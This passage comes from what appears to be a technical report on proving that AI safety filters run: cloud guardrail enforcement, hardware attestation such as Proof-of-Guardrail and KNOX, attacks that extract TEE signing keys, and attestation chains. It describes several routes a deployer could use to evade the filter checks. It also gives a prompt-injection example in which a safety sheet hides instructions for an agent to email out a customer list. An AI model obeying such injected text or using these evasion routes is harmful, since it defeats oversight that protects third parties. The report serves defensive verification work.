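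Bedrock originally applied a guardrail only if the application requested one, so a programmer could leave it out. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025) introduced a condition that an administrator can add to the access rules, which makes Bedrock reject any request that does not name the required guardrail. An organisation has to add the condition wherever it is needed, and the monitoring company Datadog sells an automated check for this, described in *IAM customer managed policies should enforce Bedrock Guardrails at runtime invocation*. The check examines permissions rather than traffic, and fails any policy that lets someone call a model without the condition.

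A newer control applies the guardrail automatically, regardless of what the application requests. AWS made it generally available in April 2026 (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). An administrator sets the rule once in the organisation's management account, and Bedrock enforces it on calls from member accounts. If an account or application has its own guardrail, Bedrock enforces them all, and the strictest setting applies.

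AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was still in preview, instructs the administrator to create a numbered version of the guardrail, which member accounts cannot modify. This helps establish identity, one of the five parts of the claim, although fixing the configuration does not by itself fix the models Amazon runs behind it. Coverage, another part, needs more care because the administrator must create the guardrail separately in every region where it should apply, and forgetting one could leave a gap.

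Input tags, which let a caller mark only part of a prompt for checking, create another gap. AWS tells administrators to set the tag option to "ignore" to prevent this kind of bypass, but the sample policy directly below that advice sets it to "honor". An administrator who pasted in the sample and changed only the guardrail's identifier would enforce a guardrail that any member account could partly avoid.

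The system handles some errors safely. If the administrator enters a malformed guardrail identifier, every Bedrock call in the target organisation fails, as AWS's *Best practices for using Amazon Bedrock policies* warns. Calls to a model that does not support guardrails also return an error.

Bedrock provides several kinds of evidence useful to an auditor. A member account can query which policy currently applies to it. Each response includes information about the enforced guardrail, and CloudTrail, Amazon's activity log, shows alerts for invalid policies. The query returns only the current policy, so it can show what applied on the date it was run but not throughout a period. The guardrail information in each response goes to the caller, who may not keep it.

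But the administrator usually works for the deployer. This kind of enforcement protects a company's managers from their own engineers, but it doesn't protect a regulator from the managers, because they can have the policy detached. An outside party could in principle hold the management account, but few firms would give a supplier that much control over their systems. Another problem is that Bedrock enforces Amazon's guardrail, while the chemistry firm's licence requires the developer's hazard classifier. The developer would first have to accept the guardrail as a substitute.

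### Permission to filter less

Every customer who buys models through Microsoft's Azure cloud can adjust the severity thresholds of the content filters, but needs Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply for that approval.

Unlike an administrator's setting on Bedrock, this approval is decided by a company other than the deployer, and an auditor can ask to see the application and the approval. If Microsoft confirmed that it had never approved the chemistry firm for modified filters, that would be decent evidence that the firm had not switched them off. It would be much weaker evidence of how strict the filters were, because the firm could have made a threshold much more lenient without asking anyone.

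Customers apply separately to modify abuse monitoring, in which Microsoft looks for patterns of misuse across requests. Normally, authorised employees may read flagged prompts and answers, using secured workstations and with a manager's approval for each access. Microsoft does not carry out this human review for customers with approved modifications, and acknowledges that detection may then be less accurate. A hospital or law firm might have a good reason to keep outsiders from reading its conversations, but this creates a problem for an auditor, because Microsoft's staff will have looked least closely at the customers allowed to depart from the standard settings. The approval shows only that the exception was legitimate when Microsoft granted it, not what the customer has done since.

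### The case for cloud providers as verifiers

So far, cloud providers have acted as suppliers with some useful controls. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that they should also secure AI systems, keep records, verify what their customers do, and sometimes enforce the rules by cutting customers off. Examples include checking that a deployed model has the right licence or certification and refusing to run one that does not.

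Heim and colleagues argue that cloud providers are well placed to help regulators oversee AI. Advanced models need so much computing power that most developers rent it, and a handful of large providers supply most of it. A regulator could therefore reach many AI companies through a few providers, much as regulators use banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities. Providers also already hold much of the evidence, because they need usage data to bill customers. Heim and colleagues think this data would probably let a provider distinguish the training of a large model from its everyday use, and measure how much computing power each consumes.

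That still falls well short of showing whether a safety filter is on. Heim and colleagues say that a provider can't currently verify detailed properties of a customer's work, such as whether a particular evaluation was run, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Whether a classifier screened each request seems to be the same kind of detail. The chemistry firm's provider might notice from usage data that a small program no longer runs beside the main model, but it could not easily tell whether the firm had disabled the classifier or moved it to another machine. Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing, which uses protected hardware such as TEEs, may eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their data.

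Their proposal is also aimed at larger customers, whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. Their definition of a compute provider excludes services that offer ready-made models, such as Bedrock, though they think the same powers could help there.

The most obvious objection is that a provider loses a customer when it cuts off a deployer. Providers often have even closer ties to AI companies. Heim and colleagues note OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google, and that many leading AI companies run large clouds of their own. They expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition because it covers so few firms. That addresses concerns about market power, but a provider might still overlook a breach by a company whose growth it profits from. A legal duty with penalties might deter this. Without one, a cloud provider has much the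 same conflict of interest as an auditor who depends on one large client.

Privacy is a harder problem. The paper argues that its records concern a small number of companies and their computing use, while data protection law mainly protects individuals. This is reasonable for counting chips and hours, but not for checking a filter on live traffic, which may mean reading what people typed, including the chemist's unpublished research. A provider could record only the time, filter version and verdict for each request. That would expose far less, but an auditor couldn't judge whether the verdicts were right.

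Some deployers own their hardware. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to large technology companies' internal computing, but these companies would then be verifying themselves, with no third party involved. A deployer could also move to a country with weaker rules, which is why they think the scheme would need international adoption.

### Open weights and the need to bind the host

Having the developer or cloud provider control the filter works only if the deployer has no usable copy of the model. If the developer releases the weights openly, the deployer can download them and run the model anywhere, with or without the filter.

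A remote filter does not solve this. AWS lets customers use its guardrails with models they host themselves, through a separate interface. The application sends some text to the guardrail, receives a verdict, and decides how to act on it. Of the five steps, AWS would control only the scoring, and the firm would control the rest. AWS could certify that it had scored 96,000 requests in July, but it could not know how many the firm had never sent.

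The filter has to be a condition of running the model, and only the host (whoever operates the machines that run it) can impose that condition. A cloud service that offers an open model through its own gateway can screen every call, as it would for a closed model. A licence might require deployers to use only hosts that screen calls, or a law might require hosts to screen them. NVIDIA's guardrail clause binds the licensee but does not require hosts to check.

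Binding the large hosts to run the filters would still help somewhat with the biggest open models. These models need expensive hardware, especially to serve many users at once, and a few providers own much of it. A deployer could move to a host that had not accepted this duty, but it would have to find one with enough capacity. Binding the large hosts would not help with smaller models that deployers can run themselves. If the chemistry assistant fits on one server in the firm's own building, the firm is its own host.

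## Hardware proof that a filter ran on a response

If the chemistry firm runs its assistant on its own server, no outside host can confirm that the hazard classifier ran, but the server's processor may be able to provide evidence that it did. Hardware attestation identifies the program that a machine loaded. To check whether the classifier screened a particular answer, a chemist also needs evidence linking that answer to the program. Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin and colleagues built on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, links them by having the hardware sign a hash of each response along with the hash of the program that released it.

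### Proof-of-Guardrail step by step

The system is meant for cases where a deployer, through negligence or malice, skips the public filter it claims to run or runs an altered version. Users should be able to detect this without seeing the deployer's system prompt or other private material. The software therefore consists of a private agent and a public program that includes the filter.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the chemistry assistant |
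|---|---|---|
| *g* | The filter | The hazard classifier, with its threshold of 0.50 |
| *f* | The wrapper, a public program that contains *g* and controls what enters and leaves the agent | The program that takes the question, runs the classifier, calls the model, and releases or refuses the answer |
| *A* | The private agent | The firm's system prompt and the instructions for its search tools |
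| *m* | The measurement, a hash of *f* | A value that the developer publishes for each approved version |
| *x*, *r* | The user's input and the response | The chemist's question and the answer |
| *d* | Hash(*x*, *r*) | A hash of that question and answer together |
| *σ* | The signed attestation document, which contains *m* and *d* | A small file that comes with the answer |

The protocol runs as follows.

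1. The firm loads *f* into an enclave, the protected area that a TEE creates, and the hardware computes *m*. Since *f* includes the filter's settings, a different threshold would give a different *m*.
2. The firm passes *A* to the running program as a secret input. This happens after the measurement, so *A* doesn't affect *m*, and *σ* reveals nothing about it.
3. The chemist sends *x*. The wrapper runs the agent, applies the filter to inputs, tool calls and outputs, and produces *r*.
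4. The wrapper computes *d* and asks the hardware to sign it together with *m*. The result is *σ*.
5. The firm returns *r* and *σ* to the chemist.

The chemist's software then checks that the signature on *σ* is valid under the platform's published certificate, which for Nitro Enclaves is Amazon's, and that *m* matches the expected value for the approved program. Finally, it hashes its own copy of the question and answer and checks that the result equals *d*.

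The hardware signs whatever hash the program gives it, so the proof depends on someone reading *f* and confirming that it computes *d* only from a response that has been through the filter. This requires *f* to be public, or at least open to someone the user trusts.

Suppose the chemist asks, "Can I heat this mixture to 80 °C?" The classifier scores the question at 0.04 and the draft answer at 0.03, both below the threshold, and the assistant replies, "Yes, in a fume hood." If the firm had raised the threshold to 0.80, *m* would not match. If it had replaced the answer with one from an unfiltered model, *d* would not match. If it had edited *σ* to hide either change, the signature check would fail. Jin and colleagues simulated these three kinds of tampering, and their checks caught all 10 alterations to the filter code, all 100 altered responses, and all 100 altered documents.

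Jin and colleagues assume an open-source filter, so that anyone can build *f* and compute *m*. The chemistry developer keeps its classifier private, so users such as the chemist would have to accept the expected value of *m* from the developer or an auditor. The measured program also has to include the classifier's weights, or *f* has to check their hash before loading them. Otherwise *m* would cover the code that calls the classifier but not the classifier itself.

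A Nitro document contains several measurements, and Jin and colleagues tell users on their project page to compare the one that covers the application code. A careful auditor would also compare the hash of the whole enclave image, because a modified operating system could interfere with unmodified filter code. The expected value on the project page differs from the one in the paper's sample conversation, presumably because the code changed in between, so users also need to know which version to expect.

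The public demonstration, a chatbot on the messaging service Telegram, leaves the user's question, *x*, out of the hash. A proof from the chatbot therefore shows that the filter passed "Yes, in a fume hood", but not which question it answered. A dishonest firm could save a signed "yes" and attach it to a question about a more dangerous mixture. The user could detect an old answer from the document's timestamp, but perhaps not one from a minute ago. Including *x* in the hash prevents this substitution, and a user who adds a random string to the question can also be sure that the proof is new.

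The checks also have to run in software that the firm doesn't control. If the firm's own web page runs them, the firm can display a green tick whatever the result.

### Delay and cost

Generating the signed document took about 98 milliseconds on average, and verifying it took about 5. Most of the added delay came from encryption and from the relays that carry network traffic in and out of the enclave, which slowed the filters and the agent's responses by 25 to 38%. For the version with the Llama Guard 3 classifier, the averages add up to about 3.5 seconds per answer in the enclave, including the signature, and 2.5 seconds outside it, a difference most chemists would accept. Response times varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are rough.

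Jin and colleagues also turned off streaming, so users waited for the complete answer, as the chemistry firm's filter policy requires anyway.

The enclave needed a machine that cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small machine that could run the same agent without an enclave. The difference is mainly due to memory, since the enclave has to hold a complete operating system and all the filter's software. Over a 30-day month, the enclave machine would cost about $138 and the small one about $7.50. A firm that runs its own large model would spend far more than either amount on the model's hardware.

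These figures do not include the cost of running an AI model inside the enclave, because the experiment did not do that.

### What a valid proof leaves open

The agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 through an external API. The wrapper also reached Llama Guard 3 through an API, OpenRouter's, which forwards requests to models on other companies' machines. The enclave could therefore prove that *f* had sent the text to the specified service and acted on the reply, but not which model had produced the reply. If the host had swapped Llama Guard 3 for a cheaper model, *m* would have stayed the same.

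The wrapper can be written to accept only the genuine service's security certificate, which rules out an impostor. The verifier must then decide whether to trust the genuine service, which may be reasonable when it belongs to an independent company. If the chemistry firm ran the classifier's API itself, the proof would be worth very little, because the firm could set up a server that returned a hazard score of 0.01 for every question.

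Putting the classifier inside the enclave would close this gap but require more memory. The version of Llama Guard 3 in the experiment has 8 billion parameters, which take up about 16 GB at two bytes each.

A filter can run and still misclassify a response. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on examples from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations between users and AI systems. It caught 54% of the unsafe examples (its recall), and 59% of the examples it flagged were unsafe (its precision), giving an F1 score, which combines the two, of 0.56 out of 1. In a live service, the 46% of unsafe examples it missed would have reached users with valid proofs attached. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety.

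The deployer can also leave the filter running and find ways around it. The project page gives the example of a fictional investment assistant with a hidden system prompt to promote its owner's stock. Proof-of-Guardrail would stop the owner from secretly switching off the assistant's fact-checking filter. But the owner could study the public filter, practice on a private copy, and write a prompt that gets misleading advice past it, with a valid proof for every answer.

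This is possible because nobody outside the firm sees *A* and the measurement doesn't cover it. The wrapper could add a hash of *A* to the signed document, which would expose any change to *A* without revealing its contents. The chemistry firm's policy already requires the system prompt to match a hash that the developer has approved, so this would be a small addition.

The problem is worse if *A* can contain executable code, because the agent might run commands inside the enclave and disable the filter after the hardware has measured it. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting *A* to non-executable material such as prompts. That would work for the chemistry assistant, but an agent that needs its own software would have to include that software in the measured program.

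Finally, a proof for one response is not evidence that the filter ran on responses without a proof. In the Telegram demonstration, users receive the signed document when they ask for it, so the operator can see who is checking. A deceptive firm could run the enclave for those users and an unfiltered server for everyone else. Users can protect themselves with software that rejects any answer without a valid proof. Under the five-part claim, this gives them evidence of execution for every answer they accept, but no evidence of coverage for anyone else.

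Having the user check for a signature is enough when the filter protects the user, as in the investment example. But the hazard classifier protects other people from a few of the users. A user who wants help with a nerve agent won't report an unsigned answer, and the regulator would object but never sees the conversation.

The developer could address this by encrypting the model's weights and releasing the key only to an enclave whose measurement matches the approved program. The firm would then have no usable copy of the model without the classifier in front of it, whether or not any user asked for proof. This wouldn't work for a model whose weights are already public. It would also fail if the firm could forge an attestation, because the developer would then send the firm the key.

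### From one response to an agent's whole run

Proof-of-Guardrail ties its proof to a single response, but an agent may take dozens of actions before responding. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extends attestation to the whole sequence of actions. KNOX is a regulatory sandbox, an isolated environment in which a regulator can watch an AI system's behavior before the system goes on the market. The EU's AI Act requires each member state to set up at least one sandbox, but does not specify the technology.

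KNOX uses one model, the planner, to plan and another, the executor, to act. Suppose a chemist asks an agent to find the supplier's safety sheet for a solvent and email it to the laboratory manager. The planner sees only the chemist's request. It writes a policy manifest that lists the expected tool calls in order, including details such as the manager's email address. The manifest also lists the applicable regulations, the permitted operations on the computer, and the conditions for stopping. The executor carries out the plan and reads whatever it finds along the way.

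The safety sheet might contain hidden instructions for the agent to send the firm's customer list to a stranger. If the executor attempts a tool call to email the list, a program called the reference monitor hashes the call and compares the result with the hash of the call expected at that point. The hashes don't match, so the monitor blocks the email and records the attempt.

Each record goes into a chain of hashes:

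*c*ᵢ = H(*c*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *seq*ᵢ ‖ *h*ᵢ)

Here *h*ᵢ is the hash of record *i*, *seq*ᵢ is its position in the run, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the values. Because each value depends on the one before, deleting, changing or reordering any record changes the final value. When several agents share a task, a further hash covers how their branches fit together. At the end, the hardware signs both hashes with a single signature that covers the entire run. Several regulators can then check the same file without trusting each other.

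Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip, both with hardware protection. They used 400 short scenarios, with simulated tools that returned placeholder replies. Using exact checks, the monitor blocked every tool call that departed from the plan and allowed every call that followed it. Some unauthorised operations came from inside a tool, where the monitor can't detect them. In a test of 100 unauthorised operations, the monitor alone stopped 74, and adding operating system restrictions stopped the rest.

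Judging whether a disclosure broke privacy law was harder because it relied on another language model, whose accuracy depended on which model acted as the executor. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the three executors, but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B, and it also blocked between 4% and 10% of lawful disclosures. As with this judge, a verifier could confirm which hazard classifier ran in KNOX and what verdict it gave, but not that the verdict was correct.

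The hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds, and each additional signature inside the enclave took about 0.1 milliseconds. Together, the checks added less than 0.5% to the time the agent's models took. This figure understates the total overhead because it excludes the slowdown from running inside protected hardware, which was less than 7% in earlier benchmarks. It also excludes the time the judge model takes to reach a verdict, which is likely to be the largest part of the overhead for a safety filter.

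KNOX would need changes before the chemistry firm could use it with customers. A plan that fixes every tool call in advance also blocks harmless improvisation, such as trying a second supplier when the first has no safety sheet. Duddu and colleagues accept this in a sandbox, where the proportion of blocked actions helps a regulator decide whether the agent is ready, but paying customers would be less willing to tolerate blocked actions. For an ordinary chatbot, they suggest replacing the plan with a judge that assesses inputs and outputs, which is close to what the chemistry firm's classifier already does.

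Another gap in the record is that the signed document shows which operating-system restrictions the manifest called for but not that the machine installed them. Duddu and colleagues admit this when they describe the design, and they leave the fix to future work. Later in the paper, they nevertheless claim that a verifier can confirm that the operating system enforced the policy. By their own description, a verifier can't yet do that from the hardware's signature alone.

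The chain also does not show when an entire run is missing. If the process crashes or the operator kills it, KNOX loses the whole record, including any partial proofs. A firm that disliked how a run was going could stop it before the final signature, and an auditor who received 500 valid records would not know about the 501st run. To detect it, the auditor would need a separate count of runs that the firm could not edit.

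### Physical access to the machine

Both systems rely on a signing key that the deployer can't obtain. In 2025, three groups of attacks, called WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that someone with physical access to a server may be able to defeat its protection. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted the keys that sign attestations. The equipment was cheap. The Belgian university KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, put the cost of the equipment for that attack at under 50 euros.

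Someone who holds such a key can sign a document with any *m* and any *d*, and it will pass all three of the chemist's checks. The TEE.fail researchers forged an Intel attestation with meaningless measurements and still got Intel's highest trust rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual, which is building a blockchain network on TEEs. The WireTap researchers used a forgery to join the test network of a privacy-focused blockchain, which then sent them a secret value. A developer that released the key to its model's weights based on an attestation could be tricked in the same way.

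Moving the classifier to a protected graphics chip would not avoid the problem. NVIDIA's attestation relies on the main processor's protected environment, and SecurityWeek reports that the TEE.fail researchers broke NVIDIA's attestation too. KNOX uses the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA hardware. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from their analysis and concede that its guarantees would apply only once manufacturers have built defenses against them.

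Intel and AMD have not promised mitigations for these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. However, AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes, released starting in December 2025, for a different attack that requires physical access and that the company also considers outside its threat model.

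Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is exactly what these products are supposed to protect against. Intel can reply that it documented the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. Still, KU Leuven describes the products as designed to shield data even from the cloud provider, and a cloud provider has physical access to its own servers. For safety filters, the objection is strongest when the deployer owns the machine, because the party being checked then has physical access to the hardware.

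To tamper with the server, a chemistry firm that rents an enclave from Amazon would need to get into an Amazon data center or bribe someone who works there. If the server is in the firm's own building, the firm can work on it for a weekend unnoticed. It also has a motive, because extracting the signing key once would let it run the assistant unfiltered and sign a valid-looking proof for every answer.

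Someone checking the proof remotely may be unable to tell whether it came from a rented Intel server or a machine in an attacker's garage. According to the Ritual employee's post, Intel's and AMD's attestations cover the protection and measurement of running software, but not who has custody of the machine.

#### Leaving the machine with a third party

The obvious remedy is to have someone else keep the machine. The chemistry firm could rent from a large cloud provider or put its server in a commercial data center whose staff control access. Intel gives similar advice in its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, telling those who rely on attestations to understand how well the platforms are physically protected.

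One reader of the forum post asked whether this means that TEEs don't work and everyone should just trust Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The author replied that TEEs fail when the attacker has physical access to the machine, and that keeping the machine at a cloud provider solves that problem. This answer works fairly well for a safety filter. Without a TEE, even an honest provider usually can't tell whether its customer's classifier is running. A TEE identifies the software, so the provider only has to keep people away from the hardware. The customer would need the provider's help to cheat, and a large provider has little reason to risk its reputation for a small customer in which it has no stake.

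Data center staff remain a risk. KU Leuven mentions maintenance workers as possible attackers and says an attack would leave no trace. The forum post argues that it would be hard to hide, because someone has to get equipment past the guards, install it and retrieve the data. Both can be right, since the machine may show no sign of tampering even if several employees know about it.

The verifier also needs evidence of who has the machine. Amazon's system provides this automatically, because only Amazon can sign a Nitro document. But according to the post, Nitro does not encrypt memory, so it does not protect against an Amazon employee with physical access. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature to the chip's. The post identifies no equivalent from Google for ordinary protected machines, although Google was reportedly working on one.

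*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard by three Intel engineers, proposes a general solution. It defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. A cloud provider, a company that manages machines or the owner itself can issue the statement, and the verifier matches it to the machine's identity in the attestation. If the statement named the chemistry firm as the owner, the developer would know to give the firm's proofs less weight.

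The proposal is at an early stage. Benny_Intel, a moderator on Intel's forum, announced a first version of the software for producing these statements, which so far extracts the machines' identities. The draft advises issuers to keep the statements short-lived, but Intel's generator makes them valid for five years by default, during which a machine can change owners several times. A statement of ownership also doesn't show who has had physical access to the machine. The Proof of Cloud alliance sends witnesses to confirm that a provider controls particular machines, but according to the forum post, it has to do this for each processor, which will not scale to large numbers.

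A reliable attestation depends on current firmware as well as custody. Tom's Hardware reports a flaw that let a malicious host forge AMD attestations through software, so a verifier has to reject machines with outdated firmware.

Some firms will insist on keeping the server in their own building, perhaps because their customers' research can't leave the premises. An outside custodian could then hold the only keys to the server room, though this would add some cost and inconvenience. Without a custodian, the proofs can still expose a filter that didn't run because its address was left blank in a settings file or a manager switched it off at peak hours, since neither involves forging a signature. They are much weaker evidence if the owner is willing to open the server and tamper with its hardware.

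## Linking the proofs from audit to live service

Suppose a trusted custodian keeps the chemistry firm's server, and every answer arrives with a valid signature. The signed document shows that a program with a certain hash released the answer. A chemist can use that only if somebody has vouched that the hash belongs to the classifier an auditor tested, and that the approval is still current. One attestation can't cover all of this. The auditor knows how the classifier did in tests but not what the server loaded this morning. The server's hardware can hash the program it loaded, but the hash doesn't show how well the program works.

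### The chain for the chemistry assistant

An attestation chain joins several signed statements, each of which refers to the one before. For the chemistry assistant, it might have seven links.

| Link | Signer | Content signed | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit result | Auditor | Hash of the classifier, its threshold, and its test results | 90 days |
| Approved version | Developer | Version number, hash of the classifier, highest permitted threshold | 14 days after a replacement appears, or 24 hours if the replacement is urgent |
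| Build record | Two builders who do not work for the firm | Hashes of the source code and the classifier, build instructions, and the resulting measurement | None, but the builders can withdraw it |
| Log entry | Operator of a public log | The position of the three statements above in the log | None |
| Platform certificate | Chip maker or cloud provider | The public key that the server's hardware uses for attestations | Set by the issuer |
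| Start-up attestation | The server's hardware | The measurement, a new public key for the enclave, and a random number from the verifier | One hour |
| Response record | The enclave, with its new key | Hash of the question and answer, hash of the classifier, verdict, and time | None, but it covers one answer only |

The firm signs none of these proofs. A verifier starts with the answer and works back. The question and answer must match the response record, and the key that signed that record must appear in the start-up attestation. The measurement in the attestation must match the build record, and the classifier's hash must appear in both the developer's list and the auditor's result.

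The dates matter as much as the hashes. If a version's approval ended in May and the server is still running it in July, the firm is in breach, even if every signature in the chain is valid. Software that checks only signatures would miss the breach.

The weakest link is the first, between the audited file and its test results. The auditor signs a hash and a set of test results, and everyone else has to trust that the results came from the file with that hash. An auditor who tested a copy on the firm's premises may not be sure that they did.

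### Running the audit inside the enclave

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) strengthen this link by running the audit itself in a TEE. They assume the model's owner won't show the auditor the weights and the auditor won't show the owner the test questions. Their protocol has three steps.

1. **Prepare.** The owner may need a smaller version of the model that fits in the enclave. The enclave takes the encrypted original, quantises it (stores each weight in fewer bits), and signs a statement linking the two hashes.
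2. **Audit.** The owner and the auditor each check the enclave's measurement and then send it their encrypted material. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score. It signs a statement that binds the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test questions, and publishes this in a transparency log.
3. **Live use.** A new enclave downloads that statement, loads the model, and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. With each response, it returns a signed statement that binds the model, the prompt, the response and the audit score.

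The same steps should work for a hazard classifier. The developer would supply the classifier, and the auditor would supply 200 hazardous requests that neither the developer nor the firm had seen. This would improve on the firm's filter policy, which relies on the developer's own test set, because a developer can train a classifier to pass a test it wrote. But if only a single score is released, a developer whose classifier stops 175 of the 200 learns very little about what to repair.

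The auditor should test the exact file that the firm will run, because the preparation step can change the model's results. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that an owner could run the full model live and treat the audit of the smaller version as a valid approximation. In their tests, the smaller version in the enclave scored 51.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the full-precision version scored 58.9%, though the two set-ups also differed in how much text the model could take in. A classifier is even more sensitive to small changes near its threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and quantisation lowers a hazardous request's score from 0.52 to 0.48, the request gets through.

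The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The team sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| | Enclave on 4 processor cores | 4 cores, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
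| Toxic outputs in the ToxicChat test | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At these speeds, a 300-token answer takes almost three minutes in the enclave and a second and a half on the graphics chip. Nearly all of the slowdown comes from the lack of a graphics chip, since the enclave was only about 10% slower than the same number of ordinary cores. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics chip, but by the paper's own figures this is the ratio for a processor without an enclave, and the ratio for the enclave is about 48. The published protocol also leaves out key rotation and protection against replayed messages, both of which a live service would need.

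### What protected graphics chips have changed

Schnabl and colleagues expected about fivefold overhead on graphics chips with built-in protection. Later measurements of the overhead from the protection itself are much lower. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that NVIDIA's H100 lost 4 to 8% of its throughput in protected mode. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found a loss of 1 to 3% on the newer B200, but 30 to 40% with standard software settings. Both work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so the lower figure probably reflects expert tuning that a small chemistry firm would have to buy or learn.

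The loss also depends on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) ran the same Llama model on an H200 and found a high overhead for short inputs and small batches, because moving data to and from the chip then takes up more of the total time. A hazard classifier that screens one short question at a time has a similar workload. It may have less overhead on an ordinary processor, because *Confidential LLM Inference* measured throughput losses under 10% for models running in Intel's processor-based TEEs.

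These benchmarks measure the model's speed but do not repeat the audit protocol. *PAL\*M* (2026) comes closer, with a design that produces signed evidence of operations such as evaluation and fine-tuning on an Intel processor and an H100. Overhead is therefore no longer a strong objection to running the audit and the live classifier in protected hardware, although someone still has to build the complete chain and test it at scale.

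### Who supplies the expected measurement

A verifier needs to know which measurement to expect, and Birkholz and colleagues call whoever supplies it the reference value provider. According to the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the details were outside the working group's charter when it wrote RFC 9334, and a later draft adds them. For the chemistry assistant, the developer or the auditor should supply the value. If the firm supplied it, the firm could run any program and declare its measurement correct.

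RFC 9334 describes two main routes for the evidence. In the *passport model*, the server gets a signed result from a verifier and shows it to anyone who asks. In the *background-check model*, the relying party receives the raw evidence and has a verifier of its choice check it.

The AI company Cohere uses both for Model Vault Encrypted, a service that runs models for businesses inside TEEs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains that customers install a small program, the proxy, which checks the service before sending it any data. On Intel machines, the server gets a signed token from Intel Trust Authority, Intel's verification service, and the proxy checks the signature. The token is valid for only a few minutes. On AMD machines, the proxy sends the server a random number, receives fresh evidence that includes it, and does the comparison itself. NVIDIA checks the evidence from the graphics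 chip against its own expected values.

Cohere publishes the other expected values as a signed policy. On AMD machines, the proxy accepts a new policy only if its signature ties it to Cohere's release process and to Rekor, a public log of software signatures. Cohere says customers don't have to take its word that the right code is running, because the code is open source and anyone can rebuild it. That is fair for customers who rebuild it or rely on someone who has. Other customers still have to trust Cohere, because it wrote the program, published the policy that approves it, and supplied the proxy that checks it.

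The chemistry case could also use both routes. The passport model suits a regulator with no special software, because the regulator could accept a signed result from a verifier it trusts. The developer would do better with a background check each time it releases the key to the model's weights, because it could apply that day's list of approved versions. A regulator reviewing March's tokens in July would find them all expired, but an expired token is still good evidence if someone outside the firm recorded when it arrived.

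### Rebuilding the program and logging it

The program that runs may not match the source code an auditor has read, because a compiler and other tools turn one into the other. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) warns that an attacker could insert malicious code during this build step. Even without an attacker, the assurance fails if one party controls the build. If the chemistry firm built the enclave program, it could add a line that skips the classifier for one customer, and the developer would find nothing wrong in the source.

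The most direct remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which the same source code and instructions always produce exactly the same file. The developer and the auditor each build the program and compare hashes. If the hashes match, either copy can be used. This is hard because a build usually has several stages, and a timestamp or an updated library at any stage changes the final hash. Where a reproducible build isn't possible, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or relying on a third party's program that others have already checked.

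A transparency log deals with a different trick, showing the auditor one program and running another. The log's operator hashes all the entries together in a tree. With four entries whose hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄, the top of the tree is

*root* = H(H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂) ‖ H(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄))

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies *h*₄ and H(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂), from which anyone can recompute the root. Such a proof needs only about 20 hashes for a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains yesterday's unchanged, so the operator can't remove an entry without detection. The operator could still show different trees to different people, and independent observers have to compare roots to catch that.

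Apple built Private Cloud Compute, which runs some of its AI features on Apple's own servers, around such a log. Willison's *11th June 2024* (2024) quotes Apple's promise to publish the software of every production build and to have users' devices send data only to servers that attest to running a listed build. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log's consistency, download each release and run it on a Mac. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports that Apple released the source code of only some components. Outsiders can therefore inspect all the programs but can't rebuild most of them from source.

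Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also rules out any mechanism for widening staff access by loading extra software onto a running server. A safety filter needs a similar rule, because the measurement doesn't cover anything loaded after start-up.

Apple's design works because a user's device won't connect to an unlisted server, and the user wants that restriction. The developer can't count on users to want the same for the hazard classifier, so the developer would have to check the log before releasing the key to the model's weights. The log only needs to include a hash of the classifier, which identifies the file the auditor tested without revealing its contents.

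### Gateways that route between providers

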